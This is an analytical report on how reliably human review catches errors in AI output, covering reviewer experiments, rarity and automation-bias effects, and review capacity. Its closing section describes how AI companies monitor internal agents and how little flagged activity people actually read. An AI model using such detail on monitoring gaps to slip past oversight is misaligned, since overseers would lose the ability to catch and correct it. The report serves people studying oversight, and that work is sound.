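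The catch rate also depends on whether it is measured per error or per paper. A reviewer who finds three or four false statements may well reject the whole paper, which would also stop the other 32. The assisted reviewers might then have a high catch rate per paper. But if the author corrects only the errors the reviewer listed and then publishes, the catch rate per error is the right one to use. The same applies to a large code change with several flaws.

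With four people in each group, these averages are very rough. The comparison also can't separate the effect of the assistant from that of the records, since the same four people had both. A test of the AI auditor working alone suggests that the records matter a lot. The auditor checked lists of 50 claims, half of them falsified. Its F1 score, which combines the share of false claims found with the share of flags that were right, was 0.965 with the records and 0.268 without them. Checking listed claims is easier than finding errors in a paper, so this doesn't mean the auditor would have beaten the human reviewers at their task.

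Most of the reviewers' findings didn't match a planted error (20 of 21 without the assistant and 19 of 33 with it). Some may still be correct, because an AI-written paper may contain errors that nobody planted.

### Clinicians and wrong advice

In 2025, Biro and colleagues tested physicians on the clinic nurse's task, reviewing AI-drafted replies to patients, using drafts with planted errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that the physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the objective errors and about the same share of omissions, which is a reduction factor of 1.3 to 1.5. The mistake in the clinic's ibuprofen draft is an objective error, and a chest-pain reply that doesn't mention an ambulance has an omission.

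Physicians caught omissions as often as added or altered content, which is somewhat surprising because an omission leaves nothing on the page to look wrong. AI checkers have more trouble with omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* tested eight designs of AI checker on clinical notes, each paired with an error-free version. The checkers ranked the faulty note below the clean one in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was added or altered content, but in only 50% to 63% when it was an omission, where chance is 50%. The paper describes its comparison with the physicians as only indicative, because they reviewed a different kind of text.

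Evidence from real use also suggests that clinicians may miss omissions more easily. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) used an automated error checker on AI-drafted replies. The drafts that clinicians used averaged 0.27 errors, 60% below the comparison rate of 0.69. However, their errors were more often subtle failures of clinical reasoning, such as not telling the patient when to seek urgent help.

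The fall from 0.69 to 0.27 would be a reduction factor of 2.6 if clinicians' choice of drafts were the only safeguard. This factor doesn't directly measure how often clinicians catch errors, because they may skip a draft that is unhelpful or badly worded without noticing any error in it, and they may correct a draft after choosing to use it. The true effect of their review could be smaller or larger.

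*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a more controlled experiment, in which Dratsch and colleagues tested radiologists with wrong suggestions. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious the image looks. They believed a new AI product was suggesting a category for each image. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

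When the AI's suggestion was wrong, the least experienced radiologists gave the correct category 19.8% of the time, those with moderate experience 24.8%, and the most experienced 45.5%. All three groups scored around 80% when the suggestion was right. These radiologists could clearly read mammograms, but a wrong suggestion still led most of them to a wrong answer. If giving the correct category counts as a catch, the reduction factors are 1.2, 1.3 and 1.8.

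*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an earlier study by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but some of it was labeled as coming from AI. Inaccurate advice made clinicians less accurate whether or not it had the AI label, so the label may not be the cause of their errors.

Clinical review can work much better than this. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, reports that human review reduced the share of speech-recognition notes with clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%, a factor of about 8. The task probably explains much of the difference. A misheard word often makes nonsense of a sentence, and a clinician who remembers what was said can check the note against that memory. A reviewer of a fluent and plausible recommendation has neither advantage. Clinicians in another study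 covered by *For the record* also put in considerable effort, spending an average of 4.5 minutes editing each draft note.

### Older experiments on code review

Research on how well people find errors in software long predates coding agents. In the 1970s, Michael Fagan introduced formal inspections at IBM, in which several programmers with assigned roles study a piece of code and then meet to list its defects. In a 2013 experiment, Edmundson and colleagues hired 30 developers to review the security of a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None found all seven, and the more experienced developers were not reliably better. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, as signal detection theory predicts when people differ mainly in how readily they report a problem.

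*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* cites research on older software that marked suspicious areas on mammograms. In that research, wrong prompts from the software made readers miss cancers they had identified without it.

In one of the newer programming experiments, Dissanayake and colleagues logged every step of each review, so they could tell whether a participant had failed to look, looked in the wrong place, misread the evidence or made a faulty repair. Both programming teams also measured reviewers' confidence alongside their accuracy, and the results show that a reviewer's confidence is weak evidence that the review is correct.

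We can't tell from the new experiments whether AI errors are harder to catch than human ones, because none of them gave reviewers a matched set of human errors for comparison. Older research found that reviewers miss many human errors too, which is a reason not to assume that AI errors are harder to catch.

### The results side by side

The table assumes that reviewers see every harmful item and that someone fixes every error they identify. The agent experiment doesn't need the second assumption because its catch rate already accounts for failed fixes. The time column is blank for experiments with no reported time.

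| Source | Reviewers | Item | Error | Time | Catch rate | Reduction factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 programmers | Short program by a coding agent | Planted silent defect | Own pace, 7.8 minutes on average | 39% | 1.7 |
| The same experiment | The 7 advanced programmers | Short program by a coding agent | Planted silent defect | Own pace | 57% | 2.3 |
| Kaufman and colleagues | 86 programmers | AI-written assertion | Models' own mistakes | Own pace, about 2 minutes | 49% | 2.0 |
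| Queen and colleagues | 4 people without an AI assistant | AI-written paper | 36 planted false statements | 1 hour | 0.7% | 1.01 |
| The same experiment | 4 people with an AI assistant | AI-written paper | 36 planted false statements | 1 hour | 9.7% | 1.1 |
| Biro and colleagues | Physicians | AI-drafted patient message | Planted errors and omissions | | 25% to 33% | 1.3 to 1.5 |
| Dratsch and colleagues | Inexperienced radiologists | Mammogram with a suggested category | Wrong suggestion | | 19.8% | 1.2 |
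| The same experiment | Moderately experienced radiologists | Mammogram with a suggested category | Wrong suggestion | | 24.8% | 1.3 |
| The same experiment | Very experienced radiologists | Mammogram with a suggested category | Wrong suggestion | | 45.5% | 1.8 |
| *For the record* | Human reviewers in healthcare | Speech-recognition note | Clinically significant error | | 88% | 8.2 |

In the table, only the speech-recognition notes reached the pharmacy's fourfold reduction, and they fell short of tenfold. Averaging the rows into a general "human detection rate" would be a mistake, because most of the variation seems to come from differences in the errors and the items.

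### Why real reviewers might do better

Participants in an experiment have little at stake. One programmer in the agent experiment said they would have checked a high-stakes task more, but "These tasks felt low stakes". A programmer who will be called at night when the pharmacy's website fails has a better reason to look closely, and already knows the code, while the participants saw each task for the first time. Some participants were beginners whom few companies would ask to approve changes, though Kaufman and colleagues found no evidence that more experienced programmers judged assertions more accurately.

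Real reviewers also often have colleagues who can check the same work. If two people each caught 39% of silent defects and their misses were independent, they would catch 63% together, for a reduction factor of 2.7. But these misses were concentrated in particular tasks, so they are unlikely to be independent, and a second reviewer would probably add less.

Tests matter even more. The silent defects were by design ones that had passed the automatic checks, so 39% is the catch rate for errors that tests have already missed. Suppose the software company's agents write 1,000 harmful changes a year, tests expose 600 of them, and the programmers fix all 600. If reviewers catch 39% of the other 400, they miss about 240. Tests and review together reduce the risk about fourfold, but review contributes only a factor of 1.7.

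If the company measures its base rate after testing, it therefore needs a catch rate for errors that pass tests, without the obvious failures.

Experiments also tend to leave out the work people do before an agent finishes. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who regularly used coding agents, most of whom had at least seven years' programming experience. Besides reviewing the result, these developers set limits beforehand on what an agent could do, worked out a plan with it, and watched it while it ran. These habits may prevent errors or catch them early. Preventing errors lowers the base rate in the formula, and a company shouldn't also count that benefit in the catch rate.

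Queen and colleagues removed the easy errors before their reviewers started, and half of the reviewers could not use AI tools. The 0.7% catch rate is therefore a poor estimate of how often a scientist with the usual software would catch errors in a paper that has a normal mix of easy and hard ones.

### Why real reviewers might do worse

The participants in these experiments encountered errors far more often than most reviewers do at work. Two-thirds of the tasks in the agent experiment had a defect, half of the assertions were wrong, and 30% of the later mammogram suggestions were wrong. At the software company, only one change in 100 is harmful. People may search less carefully when they rarely find anything.

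The programmers also had only six programs or ten assertions to review. Kaufman and colleagues chose ten because people in a pilot study began to lose attention after that. A working reviewer may have to get through more than ten items in a morning. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that agents produce more material than people can meaningfully review, and that users who must approve one request after another stop paying close attention. This position paper has no measurements of its own, so it gives a reason to expect lower catch rates in practice but no estimate of how much lower.

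The participants knew they were being watched. In the agent experiment, they wore smart glasses that tracked their gaze and a watch that recorded their heart rate, while the researchers recorded their screens and keystrokes. Kaufman and colleagues asked directly whether each assertion was correct, so nobody could approve one because they forgot to consider whether it was. At work, by contrast, a reviewer may open a change mainly to see whether it will delay a release.

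The researchers also chose items that suited an experiment. The programs were single functions with written requirements, Kaufman and colleagues dropped assertions that were too long, and Queen and colleagues dropped errors that were nearly impossible to find. By contrast, a missing permission check in the pharmacy's code might depend on three other files and an unwritten requirement.

A company's experienced staff may make the same mistakes as the participants in the agent experiment. Some of the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Participants in the experiment did the same with the silent defects. One ran the tests and the compulsory checks and, when both passed, "assumed the solution was correct".

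If a company tests its own reviewers on its own code with their usual tools, it can account for most of the reasons they might do better than the participants. The reasons they might do worse are harder to account for, because in ordinary work errors are rare and queues are long, and a test that includes enough errors to give a quick result removes both conditions.

Good professional reviewers may do substantially better than the people in these experiments. But to justify even the customary tenfold credit, they would have to miss silent defects only about a sixth as often as the 36 programmers did, and less than a quarter as often as the seven advanced ones.

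## Do reviewers catch less when errors are rare and the AI is usually right?

Reviewers probably catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare. In laboratory searches, and in one hospital's breast screening, people missed a larger share of targets when there were few of them. That evidence comes from X-rays and simple displays, so applying it to code or drafted advice is an extrapolation. If the effect does carry over, the experiments in the last section, which contained many errors, overstate the share of errors the software company's reviewers can be expected to catch. A more accurate AI would also reduce the residual risk by less than the fall in its error rate suggests, because reviewers would miss a larger share of the errors that remain.

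### How a reviewer decides what to flag

A reviewer can miss an error because it looks like sound work, or because they want a lot of evidence before they flag anything. Signal detection theory, which Gan and Gan used for their illustration, separates these two causes.

Let x be the suspicion that an item arouses in the reviewer. Harmless items differ and the reviewer's attention wanders, so x varies. In the standard version of the theory, x follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for harmless items. Harmful items have the same spread but a higher mean, d′ (read "d prime"). This is the reviewer's sensitivity, and despite the similar symbol it is not the detection rate d. The threshold for flagging is the criterion, x_c. The detection rate, which the theory calls the hit rate, and the false alarm rate are then

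d = 1 − Φ(x_c − d′)

f = 1 − Φ(x_c)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z.

A reviewer with a d′ of 0 can't tell harmful items from harmless ones. The results of the 86 programmers who judged AI-written assertions correspond to a d′ of about 0.6. Catching 99% of harmful items with a 5% false alarm rate would take a d′ of about 4.

The best place for the criterion depends on the base rate. Flagging makes sense when the expected loss from letting an item through exceeds the expected loss from a mistaken flag. If a miss costs M and a false alarm costs A, the criterion with the lowest total cost is

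x_c = d′/2 + ln[(1 − p)/p × A/M] / d′

Suppose a reviewer has a d′ of 2 and considers misses and false alarms equally bad. If half the items are harmful, the logarithm is zero, the criterion is 1, and the reviewer detects 84% of harmful items while flagging 16% of harmless ones. If 1% are harmful, the logarithm is 4.6, the criterion rises to 3.3, and the reviewer detects about 10% of harmful items, even though their d′ is still 2.

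Even a careful reviewer should let most of the harmful changes through if their only aim is to be right as often as possible. Among the software company's 100,000 changes, the stricter criterion leads to 903 misses and about 48 false alarms. Keeping the old criterion would lead to 159 misses and about 15,700 false alarms, nearly 17 times as many mistakes in total.

Making a miss count for more restores detection. The table shows the best criterion for this reviewer at a base rate of 1%.

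| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Misses per year | False alarms per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.05% | 903 | 48 |
| 10 | 44% | 1.6% | 558 | 1,600 |
| 99 | 84% | 16% | 159 | 15,700 |
| About 1,400 | 99% | 63% | 10 | 62,000 |

A company can't determine how reviewers weigh false alarms against missed flaws just by telling them how to. A programmer who hears complaints about every delayed release, but hardly ever hears about a flaw they let through, will learn to treat false alarms as the worse mistake.

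### Experiments with rare targets

Real people also react to rarity, though less than this ideal reviewer. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people search for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when 50% of the images contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports that false alarms became less common as tools became rarer, as they should if people changed their criterion for reporting a tool.

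Some of these misses may have been slips. In easy searches, people can get into a rhythm of answering "no target" and press the button too soon. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, describe experiments in which the effect disappeared once people could correct their last answer. The effect remained in harder searches.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) provide the best workplace evidence in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*. Over nine months, they slipped 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into a hospital's ordinary screening work, slowly enough that only about 1% of all the cases had cancer. The 14 radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a single session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12%. The reduction factor was 3.3 in the clinic and 8.3 in the session. Seven of the 15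 cancers that the practice had missed during normal work were found by all six radiologists in the session.

The radiologists knew that the session was a study, so the two settings differed in more than rarity. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, where the patients seemed real. That is reasonable but not conclusive, because people may also take more care when they know someone is testing them. The false positive rate was 27% in the session and 20% in the clinic, a difference that could be due to chance. An ideal radiologist who weighed misses against false positives the same way in both settings would have required enough evidence in the clinic to produce almost no false positives.

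If rarity affected the programmers who judged assertions as strongly as it affected these radiologists, measured on the theory's scale, the programmers' detection rate would fall from 49% to about 25% at a base rate of 1%. Review would then reduce the risk by a factor of 1.3 instead of 2. This estimate is a guess because it applies data on radiologists to programmers, but it would also be a guess to assume that the programmers' detection rate would not fall.

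In some experiments, rarity did not make people worse at the task. In laboratory work by Gur and colleagues (cited by Evans and colleagues), radiologists' overall ability to separate diseased from healthy cases did not depend on how common disease was. A later analysis of the same data found that their confidence ratings did shift, which is consistent with a change in how much evidence they needed to call a case diseased. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and similarly found that people became much more reluctant to report a target when targets were rare. Their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not change consistently, and professional searchers showed no reliable difference from novices.

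Caruso and colleagues also found signs of publication bias, with small studies reporting the largest effects. The effect was bigger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right, since people who are repeatedly told "correct, no target" learn to expect no target. In some recent experiments without feedback, the effect disappeared, and in some sorting tasks people instead began to count borderline cases as members of the rare category. Most reviewers of AI output get little immediate feedback, so laboratory results may exaggerate the problem for them. However, the radiologists in the clinic also got little immediate feedback, and they still missed more.

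Reviewers may also miss a rare type of error when errors in general are common. In the phone game Airport Scanner, players look for illegal items in X-rayed bags. They spotted 92% of items when the type appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% for the 30 types that each appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Half the bags contained something illegal, so the players' general vigilance was not the issue, the researcher Stephen Mitroff told Medical Xpress (2013). The players had also had less practice recognising the rarest items. At the pharmacy, reviewers who find untidy code every day might still overlook the year's one missing permission check.

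### Rarity and tiredness

Attention also declines over time. In classic vigilance experiments, people watching for a brief signal, such as a flicker on a display, detect fewer signals as the watch goes on. Code review is different because a change stays on the screen until the reviewer decides about it. But the rarity effect appears even when people can look for as long as they like.

Shorter sessions and more breaks might help with fatigue, but a well-rested reviewer still knows that 99 changes in 100 are fine. The two problems do overlap, however. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tracked how often 60 people's thoughts drifted while they searched for targets at base rates of 10% and 50%. They blame drifting attention for most of the missed rare targets, whereas Caruso and colleagues emphasise the criterion. If Dewis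 and colleagues are right, raising the penalty for misses may do less than the theory predicts.

### Accepting what the AI proposes

Unlike a luggage screener, who has only the image, a reviewer of AI output also has the AI's own answer, which is usually fluent and comes from a system with a good record. This encourages automation bias, which, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, includes discounting information that contradicts the output. A good record is evidence that the next output is sound, so it is reasonable to give it some weight. Reviewers show automation bias when they give it too much weight despite signs in the item that the output is wrong.

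Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to enable the people overseeing a high-risk system to stay aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that this is the only psychological bias the Act names. They object that the duty falls on the provider, although the organisation using the system controls many of the causes, such as workload and incentives.

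In the largest recent experiment, reported in *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people each checked ten figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. Participants typically saw a figure "according to the AI" and were asked whether it was correct. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves, copying the kinds of mistakes that language models make. They randomly varied whether participants who rejected a figure had to enter the right one, whether the first three figures were all correct or all wrong, and whether the most accurate tenth of participants would earn a £0.75 bonus. They scored the answers on the last seven figures, four of which were wrong.

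Participants who had to supply a correction accepted more wrong figures but rejected fewer correct ones, and their overall accuracy was no worse (68%, compared with 66% for the others). Flagging took more work, so people became less willing to flag, which signal detection theory calls a shift in criterion. That shift is harmless if both mistakes are equally serious, but bad for a safety case in which misses are much worse than false alarms. Many review systems create the same bias, since approving a change takes one click and rejecting it takes a written explanation.

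The bonus had no clear effect, perhaps because it was small, and the first three figures had no clear effect either. People with favourable attitudes to AI accepted more wrong figures than sceptics did, but fewer than half of the participants answered the attitude survey. The type of error made the largest difference. Participants caught 82% of altered digits but only 31% of the errors that required them to apply the accounting rules. Unlike the programmers in the last section, they spent no longer on the answers they got right than on those they got wrong.

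The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites this experiment as evidence of automation bias. The experiment shows that people let wrong suggestions through when rejecting them takes effort, but it can't show that the AI label caused this, because every figure had that label.

Experts may be less prone to automation bias. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Those four all tested experts on realistic tasks, while several of the nine used online workers with no stake in the result. Yet the 27 radiologists described in the last section were experts doing their own job, and wrong suggestions misled most of them.

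### Why a more reliable AI can make review worse

Economists have a different explanation for why review weakens, which would hold even for people with no biases. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) models a worker whose chance of correcting an AI error depends on the worker's effort. If pay depends only on whether the final result is right, effort raises the worker's pay only in the rare cases where the AI was wrong.

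Suppose a reviewer values the effort of reading a change carefully at £15, and careful reading raises the chance of catching an error by 50 percentage points. If a fraction p of changes are harmful, the bonus for a correct result must be at least £15 / (0.5 × p) to make careful reading worth the effort. That is £300 per change if 10% of changes are harmful, £3,000 at 1% and £30,000 at 0.1%. Bastani and Cachon (2025) described an early version of this result, and the 2026 paper proves that the cost grows without limit as the AI approaches perfection.

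A more accurate AI can make the combined result worse if reviewers respond by checking less. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time and a reviewer corrects 80% of its errors, 2% of results remain wrong. If the AI's error rate drops to 5% and the reviewer stops checking, 5% are wrong.

*The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) adds that workers decide how much effort to make based on how good they think the AI is, so a mistaken belief can cancel out an improvement in the AI. Reviewers may not discover the mistake. The paper cites a theoretical analysis by De Véricourt and Gurkan in which people who supervise a machine never learn whether it is better than they are, partly because they don't explore enough.

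Skill can also fade, which would reduce sensitivity itself. In a model that *The Institutional Window* (2026) takes from Singh and colleagues, people learn from working through the AI's failures and lose skill on cases they leave to the AI. To maintain their skill, they must work through a share of cases equal to γ / (φ × π + γ), where π is the AI's failure rate, φ is the rate of learning and γ is the rate of loss. If φ and γ are equal, the share is 91% when the AI fails one time in ten and 99% when it fails one time in 100. These results come from equations, not observations of staff, but they suggest why reviewers at a company with a very good AI might be less able to replace it.

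### What this does to the safety argument

If detection were constant, halving the base rate would halve the number of escaped errors. If the detection rate changes from d₁ to d₂ when the base rate changes from p₁ to p₂, then

escapes after / escapes before = (p₂ / p₁) × (1 − c × r × d₂) / (1 − c × r × d₁)

If reviewers check every output and correct every error they catch, the last factor is the new miss rate divided by the old one. Any rise in the miss rate therefore offsets some of the benefit of having fewer errors. More errors escape if halving the base rate more than doubles the miss rate. That can't happen when reviewers already miss at least half of the errors, because the miss rate can't exceed 100%.

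Suppose the software company gets a better model and its base rate falls from 1% to 0.5%, so that its agents submit 500 harmful changes a year instead of 1,000. The number that get past review depends on how the reviewers react to the lower rate. In the mammography study, a 50-fold fall in the base rate raised the miss rate 2.5 times, which is about 18% per halving if the increase is spread evenly. The 2005 luggage experiment gives about 29% per halving. The last two rows use the ideal reviewer with a d′ of 2, who gives misses and false alarms the same relative weight as before and adjusts the criterion to the new base rate.

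| How reviewers react | Detection before | Detection after | Escapes before | Escapes after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 90% | 90% | 100 | 50 |
| As in the mammography study | 90% | 88.2% | 100 | 59 |
| As in the luggage experiment | 90% | 87.1% | 100 | 65 |
| Ideal reviewer, a miss costs 99 false alarms | 84% | 74% | 159 | 129 |
| Ideal reviewer, a miss costs about 1,400 false alarms | 99% | 97.6% | 10 | 12 |

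In the last row, the AI makes half as many errors, but more errors escape review. The company tolerates ten escapes a year, so its required reduction factor falls from 100 to 50 and its reviewers need to detect only 98% of harmful changes. They detect 97.6%, so the safety case fails, although it held for the old, less reliable model. The reviewer's new criterion is still reasonable. If one escape is as bad as 1,400 false alarms, two more escapes do less harm than the 13,000 or so false alarms that the new criterion avoids. For a reviewer with a d′ of 2, halving the AI's errors increases escapes whenever detection starts above about 96%, which is the range that strict tolerances require.

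The middle rows are probably closer to the truth, because people adjust less than the ideal reviewer does. Escapes still fall by 35% to 41% in those rows, but each row rests on two measurements, none at a base rate below 1%. In Airport Scanner, players' miss rate was about nine times as high for the rarest items as for the common ones. If the rarest items were less than nine times rarer, players would have missed more of them in total, but the published frequency bands are too broad to tell how much rarer they were.

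Improving the model is therefore still worthwhile in most cases, but it would be a mistake to calculate the new residual risk using reviewers' detection rate from the old model.

### Remedies

Most attempts to overcome the rarity effect have failed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including forcing people to answer more slowly and having two people search together. The only one that raised detection of rare targets was adding short bursts of images in which half contained a target and people got feedback on their answers. Between bursts, people then found rare targets as often as common ones, but they also raised more false alarms.

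In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) scattered the extra test items through the work instead, much as airport security systems insert images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags. Their participants searched for particular letters among similar ones. In one experiment, adding 50 test items to 150 real ones raised detection from 68.0% to 75.6% without a significant increase in false alarms. That would improve the reduction factor from 3.1 to 4.1, but reviewers would have a third more items to check.

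The benefit depended on what the test items contained. When all of them showed one letter, people got no better at finding the other. A software company that planted only injection flaws might therefore make its reviewers better at spotting those but not missing permission checks. Chen and Howe had less success when they replaced one of two initial readers with many test items, which brought the apparent base rate to 44%. Hits and false alarms both seemed to rise, but Chen and Howe found no convincing gain in sensitivity over two readers, so they advised against a clinical trial.

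Asking a different question can remove the rarity effect in the laboratory. Becker and colleagues cite an experiment in which the effect vanished when people had to pick the item that most resembled the target, whether or not a target was present. The effect returned in a later experiment that then asked whether the chosen item was a target. Asking reviewers to name the riskiest line of every change might direct their attention well, but they would still have to decide whether to block the change, and the effect could return at that step.

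*Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that rewarding some targets more than others improved detection of rare ones, but how common a target was still influenced people more than its reward did.

An obvious remedy for automation bias is to have people judge before they see the AI's answer. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in an image, then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. In 560 assessments, wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgement 38 times (7%), and good advice led them to fix a wrong one 29 times. The 7% is low compared with the figures for the radiologists who saw wrong suggestions from the start. But the tasks were different and no group of pathologists saw the AI's estimate first, so we can't tell from this experiment how much judging first helped. Judging first is also hard to apply to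 long outputs, since a programmer who writes the code before reading the agent's version saves no work. Writing down the requirements and a few test cases beforehand would take less work, but this substitute is untested.

Hiding the AI's verdict and showing only its evidence has better support. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people checked factual claims on which the AI had relatively low confidence. Seeing only the evidence raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% on claims the AI had judged correctly, and their accuracy did not fall on claims it had got wrong (64.0%, compared with 61.5% without help). The forms of help that raised accuracy most when the AI was right lowered it most when the AI was wrong, and brought no overall gain. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found a similar imbalance in a later experiment. Help that revealed the AI's leading answers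 added 17.4 percentage points where the AI was right but no significant amount where it was wrong, and a safety argument needs the reviewer only where the AI is wrong.

Better displays can also give reviewers unwarranted confidence. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an interface that listed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident in their decisions, but they were not meaningfully more accurate.

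## How much AI output do people actually review?

Engineers report that people still look at most AI-written code before it is merged. Inside AI companies, the share of AI agents' activity records that people read as a safety check is closer to one in a million. Coverage in the formula depends on how much of the harmful output people read, so neither of these shares measures it.

### The capacity limit

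Let V be the number of items submitted in a period, L the hours that a proper review of one item takes, and C the hours that reviewers have. Naito states the condition for reviewing everything properly as

V × L ≤ C

If V × L is larger than C, reviewers can properly review at most a share C / (V × L) of the items. They have to leave the rest unread or spend less time on each item.

Suppose a team at the software company submits 1,000 changes a month and each takes 15 minutes to review. Reviewing them all takes 250 hours, which is exactly the time the reviewers have. Ten of the changes are harmful, and the reviewers detect and fix 80% of those, so two get through review. Then the team gets faster coding agents and its output doubles. It now submits 20 harmful changes a month, and reviewing every change properly would take 500 hours.

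In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) borrows an assumption from search theory that a reviewer who has not yet found an error is equally likely to find it in each further minute. Under this assumption, the miss rate falls exponentially with review time. If it is 20% after 15 minutes, it is the square root of 0.2, or about 45%, after 7.5 minutes.

| Response to the doubling | Harmful changes reviewed | Detection rate | Escapes a month |
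|---|---|---|---|
| (Before the doubling) | 10 of 10 | 80% | 2 |
| Double the reviewers' hours | 20 of 20 | 80% | 4 |
| Halve the time per change | 20 of 20 | 55% | 8.9 |
| Review a random half | 10 of 20 | 80% | 12 |
| Review the riskier half, if it holds 90% of the harmful changes | 18 of 20 | 80% | 5.6 |

If the company doubles its output without adding reviewers, between 2.8 and 6 times as many problems get past review. In this case, skimming everything catches more than reading a random half, because reviewers find the most problems in the first few minutes. Reading half could work better for changes that reviewers can't understand until they've spent ten minutes learning the surrounding code.

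Naito shows that if the review load grows by a fixed percentage each year, adding capacity, for example by hiring reviewers, only postpones the point at which the load exceeds it. With 30% annual growth, doubling capacity delays that point by 2.6 years, and permanently cutting the load by 95% delays it by 11.4 years. Naito is writing about institutions that anyone can submit to, such as courts and patent offices. The Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as the month before, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. A company that runs its own agents is in a better position because it can limit how much they submit.

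### What reviewers do with less time

Patent examination offers some evidence from real work. In research that Naito cites, examiners got fewer hours for each application after they were promoted. They then searched less for earlier inventions and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were less likely to be valid on average. Promotion presumably didn't make the examiners less skilled, so the lost time is the more likely cause.

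In terms of the formula, these examiners kept their coverage at 100% while their detection rate fell. An office that only counted reviewed applications would not have noticed the drop. The evidence doesn't cover AI-written applications or show how far detection falls for each lost hour, so the 55% in the table remains an assumption. But it does suggest that reviewers under time pressure approve more, which is worse for a safety case than rejecting more.

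### Code review in 2026

*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. LeadDev, a publisher for software engineers, ran the survey, and CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored it. CodeRabbit benefits if people believe that human reviewers can't keep up, so the answers about bottlenecks deserve some caution.

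Of the respondents, 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. Half said pull requests per developer had risen by at least 25% since they adopted AI coding tools, and 67% said pull requests had grown larger. Both V and L therefore seem to be rising. If each rose by 25%, the load would rise by 56%.

Even so, 82% said that developers manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. The reviews these respondents described were fairly shallow, though. When they review AI-generated code, 58% said they understand what a change is for but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly check that it runs and passes its tests. The programmers who missed silent defects in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment had often done little more than that.

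Few of these organisations could work out what their reviews achieve. Only 22% of respondents said their organisation tracks defects that reach production, while 30% said it tracks how much AI text it pays for.

### Agent records at Anthropic and OpenAI

AI companies also monitor their internal agents, but people read very little of the agents' output. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) of the safety organisation Apollo Research use the companies' published figures to estimate how much people read.

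An estimate for Anthropic combines a publication on the pace of AI development with the company's August 2026 risk report. Anthropic's monitors flag one or two records in every thousand, or roughly 100,000 a week, which implies a total of 50 to 100 million records a week. After software has filtered and summarised the flags, people read about 50 records a week, or 0.00005% to 0.0001% of the total. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentator's reading of the risk report, also says about 50 a week and adds that researchers who specialise in controlling AI systems do the reading.

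Anthropic did not publish the total number of records, so the percentage is Apollo's inference. It also covers only the company's most-used internal platform.

Apollo infers that OpenAI's monitors escalated 0.001% to 0.01% of coding agents' records for review. It cites OpenAI's March 2026 account of its monitoring, which describes about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts from tens of millions of records. That fits the range, since 1,000 alerts would be 0.01% of 10 million records and 0.001% of 100 million. The share that someone read closely could be lower.

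These percentages cover only dedicated safety review. They leave out the large amount of review that engineers do when they watch an agent work or approve the code it wrote. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, human code review has become the new bottleneck at Anthropic. People at Anthropic therefore see more than a millionth of what its agents produce.

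Reviewers also read records after the agent has acted. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic as saying that reviews almost always happen within a week. In one incident at OpenAI, a monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began looking three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. If the harm is complete before anyone reads the record, the correction rate for that harm is zero, however many records people review.

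### From the share read to coverage

A tiny share of records read can still include most of the harmful ones. When people read only what a monitor flags, coverage has two factors:

c = (share of harmful items that the monitor flags) × (share of those flagged items that a person reads)

The second factor covers only harmful flagged items. At Anthropic, people read about one flag in 2,000, but they may read nearly all the flags on harmful items if the filter between the monitor and the reader works well.

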